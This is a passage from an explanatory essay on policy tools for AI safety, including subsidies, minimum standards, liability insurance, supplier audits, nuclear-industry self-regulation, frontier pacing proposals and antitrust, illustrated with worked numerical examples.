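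When partial protection costs 17, however, both developers may be stuck not investing. Paying one of them slightly more than 3 is enough to make it invest, and the other then invests without help. A one-off payment can change their behavior permanently, because protection is worth 20 to each developer as long as the other has it, so neither has a reason to stop investing when the subsidy ends.

The fall in other firms' effort is sometimes harmless. In the earlier research example, a search for a shared flaw costs 25 and neither developer searches. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 to one developer starts a search. The other then has even less reason to search, but a second search would cost more than it was worth to the two combined.

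In a supply chain, the subsidy also has to reach the right company. Tsoy finds that subsidizing firms that build on a language model makes the final products safer if those firms still do their own safety training. If the model's supplier already does so much that those firms do none, the subsidy has to go to the supplier. Tsoy suggests paying for part of the subsidy with higher taxes on the companies involved, since they would jointly benefit from the extra training.

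### Minimum standards

A rule that every developer must invest solves the coordination problem directly. When partial protection costs 17, the rule lowers each developer's expected total cost from 44 to 17, and both would keep complying without enforcement. When complete protection costs 30, the same rule forces a second investment that costs more than it saves.

Standards can also backfire when two companies contribute to the same product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share revenue that grows with its safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case in which the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 4 to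 revenue, and adding x units costs a company x².

| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 for the specialist's product | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.8 for the specialist's product | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.2 for the specialist's product | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | About 0 |
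| 2.2 for the product and 1.1 for the developer's model | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With a standard of 1.8, the developer can stop working on safety because the law requires the specialist to make up the difference. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget, and the product ends up less safe than it would be without a standard. A standard of 1.4 is too low to make this profitable for the developer. A standard of 2.2 makes the product safer, but the specialist does nearly all the safety work and earns almost nothing.

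Laufer and colleagues recommend the remedy in the last row, regulating both companies. Each company's safety work raises the other's revenue, so without a rule both do too little. Suitable standards commit both to doing more, and both earn more than they would have without regulation. Backfiring is common in the model, and can happen whenever, without the rule, the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

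In Tsoy's later model, unlike in Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum standard for the firms that build on a language model never reduces safety investment. A very strict standard may lead those firms to stop using the language model, and a strict standard for its supplier may drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and do not directly model bargaining and competition among the downstream firms.

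The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two companies agree on how to share revenue before the developer does its safety work, so the developer keeps the same share even if it does none. Tsoy's supplier does its safety training first and negotiates afterwards. Its customers will then pay more for access to a safer model, because it saves them training that the law would otherwise make them pay for. A developer that sells access to a finished model seems closer to Tsoy's supplier, while one that signs a long-term revenue-sharing deal before building the model is closer to the case that backfires.

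Both models assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish every breach. That is plausible for common errors such as toxic answers, but much less plausible for failures as rare as those in Anthropic's test records. For such rare failures, a standard would have to require precautions that an inspector can check, such as disconnecting a test machine from the internet.

### Liability and insurance

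Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, whether or not that harm spreads. It suits direct harm and does not require estimating a quantity like b, but it is weak when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

Suppose a start-up with assets of $5 billion has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would turn down a safety measure that removed the risk for $100 million a year, even though the measure would prevent twice that much expected harm.

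A law requiring $20 billion of insurance could correct this. If the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected claims, the start-up would pay $200 million a year without the measure and nothing with it, so it would adopt the measure. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up has adopted it. If the premium is $200 million either way, the start-up has less reason to invest in safety than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

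*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect a client, set its premium accordingly, refuse to cover it, pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But they sometimes charge too little to win business, or reward clients for filling in forms. The author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI products, so his favourable view of insurance should be read with some caution. His main proposal, however, is a single specialised insurer that the developers might own.

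Trout concluded that companies' inability to pay is not the main problem, despite having expected it to be. The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers can cover, though some start-ups could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep that much in cash.

According to Trout, the larger problem is that only some kinds of safety work attract customers. A developer that stops its model from inventing facts has a better product to sell, so competition encourages that work. Preventing a disaster that may never happen gives a developer little to advertise. Exploratory research into such disasters is also expensive at the start, and rivals can use the results. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.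 The survey measured researchers' opinions and is weak evidence of how much companies spend.

An insurer that covered every leading developer for catastrophes would gain from research that made any of them safer, so it would not be deterred, as a single developer is, by benefits that spill over to other developers. Trout expects it to pay for better tests of dangerous abilities and better ways of controlling untrustworthy AI agents. It would not pay for entirely new ways of building AI unrelated to its clients' existing products, so public grants would still be necessary. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless a government requires developers to buy this cover.

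Accidents with a shared cause are harder to insure. La describes earlier research suggesting that the cyber-insurance market may fail because linked incidents can bring an insurer many claims at once. If one fault caused accidents at four developers in the same month, an insurer covering all four would have to pay four claims.

### Auditing suppliers and sharing what they find

In the network models, health authorities get the most from each dose by vaccinating hubs. The better counterpart for AI is to audit suppliers that several developers share, such as testing companies and cloud providers, and to report any fault to all their clients at once. Concentrating safety rules on the best-connected developer would not have worked as well in the Irregular case, where the hub was a supplier and better protection at any one developer would not have protected the others.

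Reporting faults quickly matters because other developers who use the same tool stay exposed until they hear about the problem. Suppose one of four developers discovers a fault in a shared tool, and the fault gives each of the other three a 10% chance of an incident every month. If they hear about it three months later, the delay causes 0.9 incidents on average.

A developer that finds the fault may also have a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a rival's accident can bring it customers. Requiring the supplier to tell everyone takes the decision away from the developer. Amodei proposes a related duty for developers in a November 2026 essay, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly.

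Public disclosure can reduce trust in developers that did nothing wrong, a drawback that a private warning does not have. A supplier could first warn its clients, within hours and with the technical details they need to fix the fault, and publish an account for everyone else later.

Amodei also wants government agencies or licensed private testers to examine frontier models, and independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access. Lifland, an AI forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports both ideas. These measures would add checks on each developer, but if every company relied on the same evaluators, one mistake could affect them all. Irregular was itself a company developers had hired to find dangers. Using several evaluators with different methods would reduce this risk but cost more.

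Developers could also outsource some of their security to a single provider, which would have a reason to consider the harm each client can do to the others. La reports that Zhao and colleagues found firms have an incentive to do this only when there are few of them. There are few leading AI developers, so this may be more realistic for them than for firms in most industries, though it would again make the provider a possible common cause of failure.

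### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Audits and liability do little about shared reactions, in which customers or governments turn against every developer after an accident at one. The American nuclear power industry faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to Trout, plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other", because the public did not distinguish careful operators from careless ones. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, the case began to expose poor practices at both companies, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

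The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. It relies mostly on pressure from other operators, but also on insurance and regulation. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together, sells policies only to INPO members and considers the inspections when it sets premiums. A federal regulator can also revoke a plant's licence. INPO once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by passing damaging information to that regulator.

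Trout considers INPO an unusually successful case of self-regulation, which fits the earlier evidence that a self-regulatory body in the chemical industry reduced the damage one company's accident did to others. But shared financial risk did not lead nuclear plant operators to create INPO. They already had liability insurance, and since 1975 the law had required them to share the largest losses from an accident anywhere in the industry, yet they built a serious inspection body only after Three Mile Island, when they saw what was at stake.

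AI developers also compete more directly than American electricity companies did at the time. Those companies mostly served their own regions, so an inspector who praised one plant did not take customers from another. An AI developer might worry that inspectors would pass its methods to rivals, or might welcome a bad report on one of them. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as a possible beginning but thinks it has a very long way to go.

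Sharing information would help even if no developer were selfish. Suppose a new kind of system is dangerous, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe and releasing it. The chance of a release is 5% with one developer, 23% with five who decide independently, and 40% with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Subsidies do not address it, because nobody is trying to save money. Requiring developers to show their evidence to the others, or to a common inspector, before a release would help.

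### The proposal to slow down

Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the day it appeared. Axios had reported in July that Altman said on a podcast that companies "may have to pace" development while society adapts. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, now has 1,386 signatories, but it asks only for the tools for a slowdown and does not call for an immediate one.

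AI developers are in a race in which a disaster would harm every competitor. Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals can hold back without a government if the danger is great enough and each can see what the others are doing. They also note the common criticism that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists similar complaints about the July statement, along with complaints that it is naive about China and that the companies could stop the work themselves.

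The charge that such rules protect incumbents has some merit. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% at one that earns $50 million. A limit on everyone's speed would also keep the leader in front. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, only firms at the frontier hold back, and letting smaller firms catch up adds no danger because the risk depends on the most capable firm. Rules that applied only above a high level of capability would work similarly and would spare most start-ups the expense.

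The employees' other point was that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is easier to assess now that one has tried. According to Amodei's account, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei calls this "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

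In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so most of the progress still happens. Six weeks may still be a large sacrifice for a company in a close race, even if it makes little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic may also fall less than six weeks behind if research continues. The delay could still be worthwhile if it leaves the next model better aligned and harder to steal.

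Amodei's proposed waiting period would have a larger effect. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model as Lifland, so its results are not independent confirmation.

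| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

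### Antitrust, verification and outsiders

An agreement among competitors to delay releases resembles a cartel, because companies that jointly limit what they sell can raise prices. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning other developers about a faulty supplier or publishing a test for dangerous behaviour doesn't limit anyone's output, so it should be much easier to defend than a joint decision about when to train the next model.

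Exempting everything that companies call safety cooperation from antitrust law could reduce safety. In Tsoy's model, competing firms spend more on preventing everyday errors than would maximise their joint profit, so they would choose a lower level of spending if they could agree on one. For such errors, antitrust law can protect safety as well as prices. An exemption would make more sense for catastrophic risks, where competition gives developers too little reason to act. A government could avoid much of the difficulty by imposing the same rule on every company, because companies that obey a law do not need an agreement. Trout argues that compulsory insurance through a jointly owned insurer could give cooperation on safety similar legal protection.

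Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not only temporary slowdowns. A company cannot respond to a rival's hidden progress, so an agreement needs someone who knows what each company is doing internally. Evaluators with employee-level access could check whether staff were using a new model during its waiting period. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and doubts Amodei's alternative of blocking models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safety measures. That alternative requires judging how safe a model is, which is harder than measuring computing power and which experts often cannot settle.

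Companies that do not join limit how long any agreement can last. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the members progress at 60% of full speed, for example, and an outsider nine months behind goes at full speed, the outsider gains 0.4 months of progress every month and catches up in just under two years. After that, its models are the most advanced, and further restraint by the members no longer lowers the risk. If the outsider learns partly from the members' work, its progress will slow too, and the members' lead will last somewhat longer.

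Fudan University summarises a proposal for a pause that tries to avoid this. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, on the same conditions and with effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without improving safety much. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore pause research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate a deal with China. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
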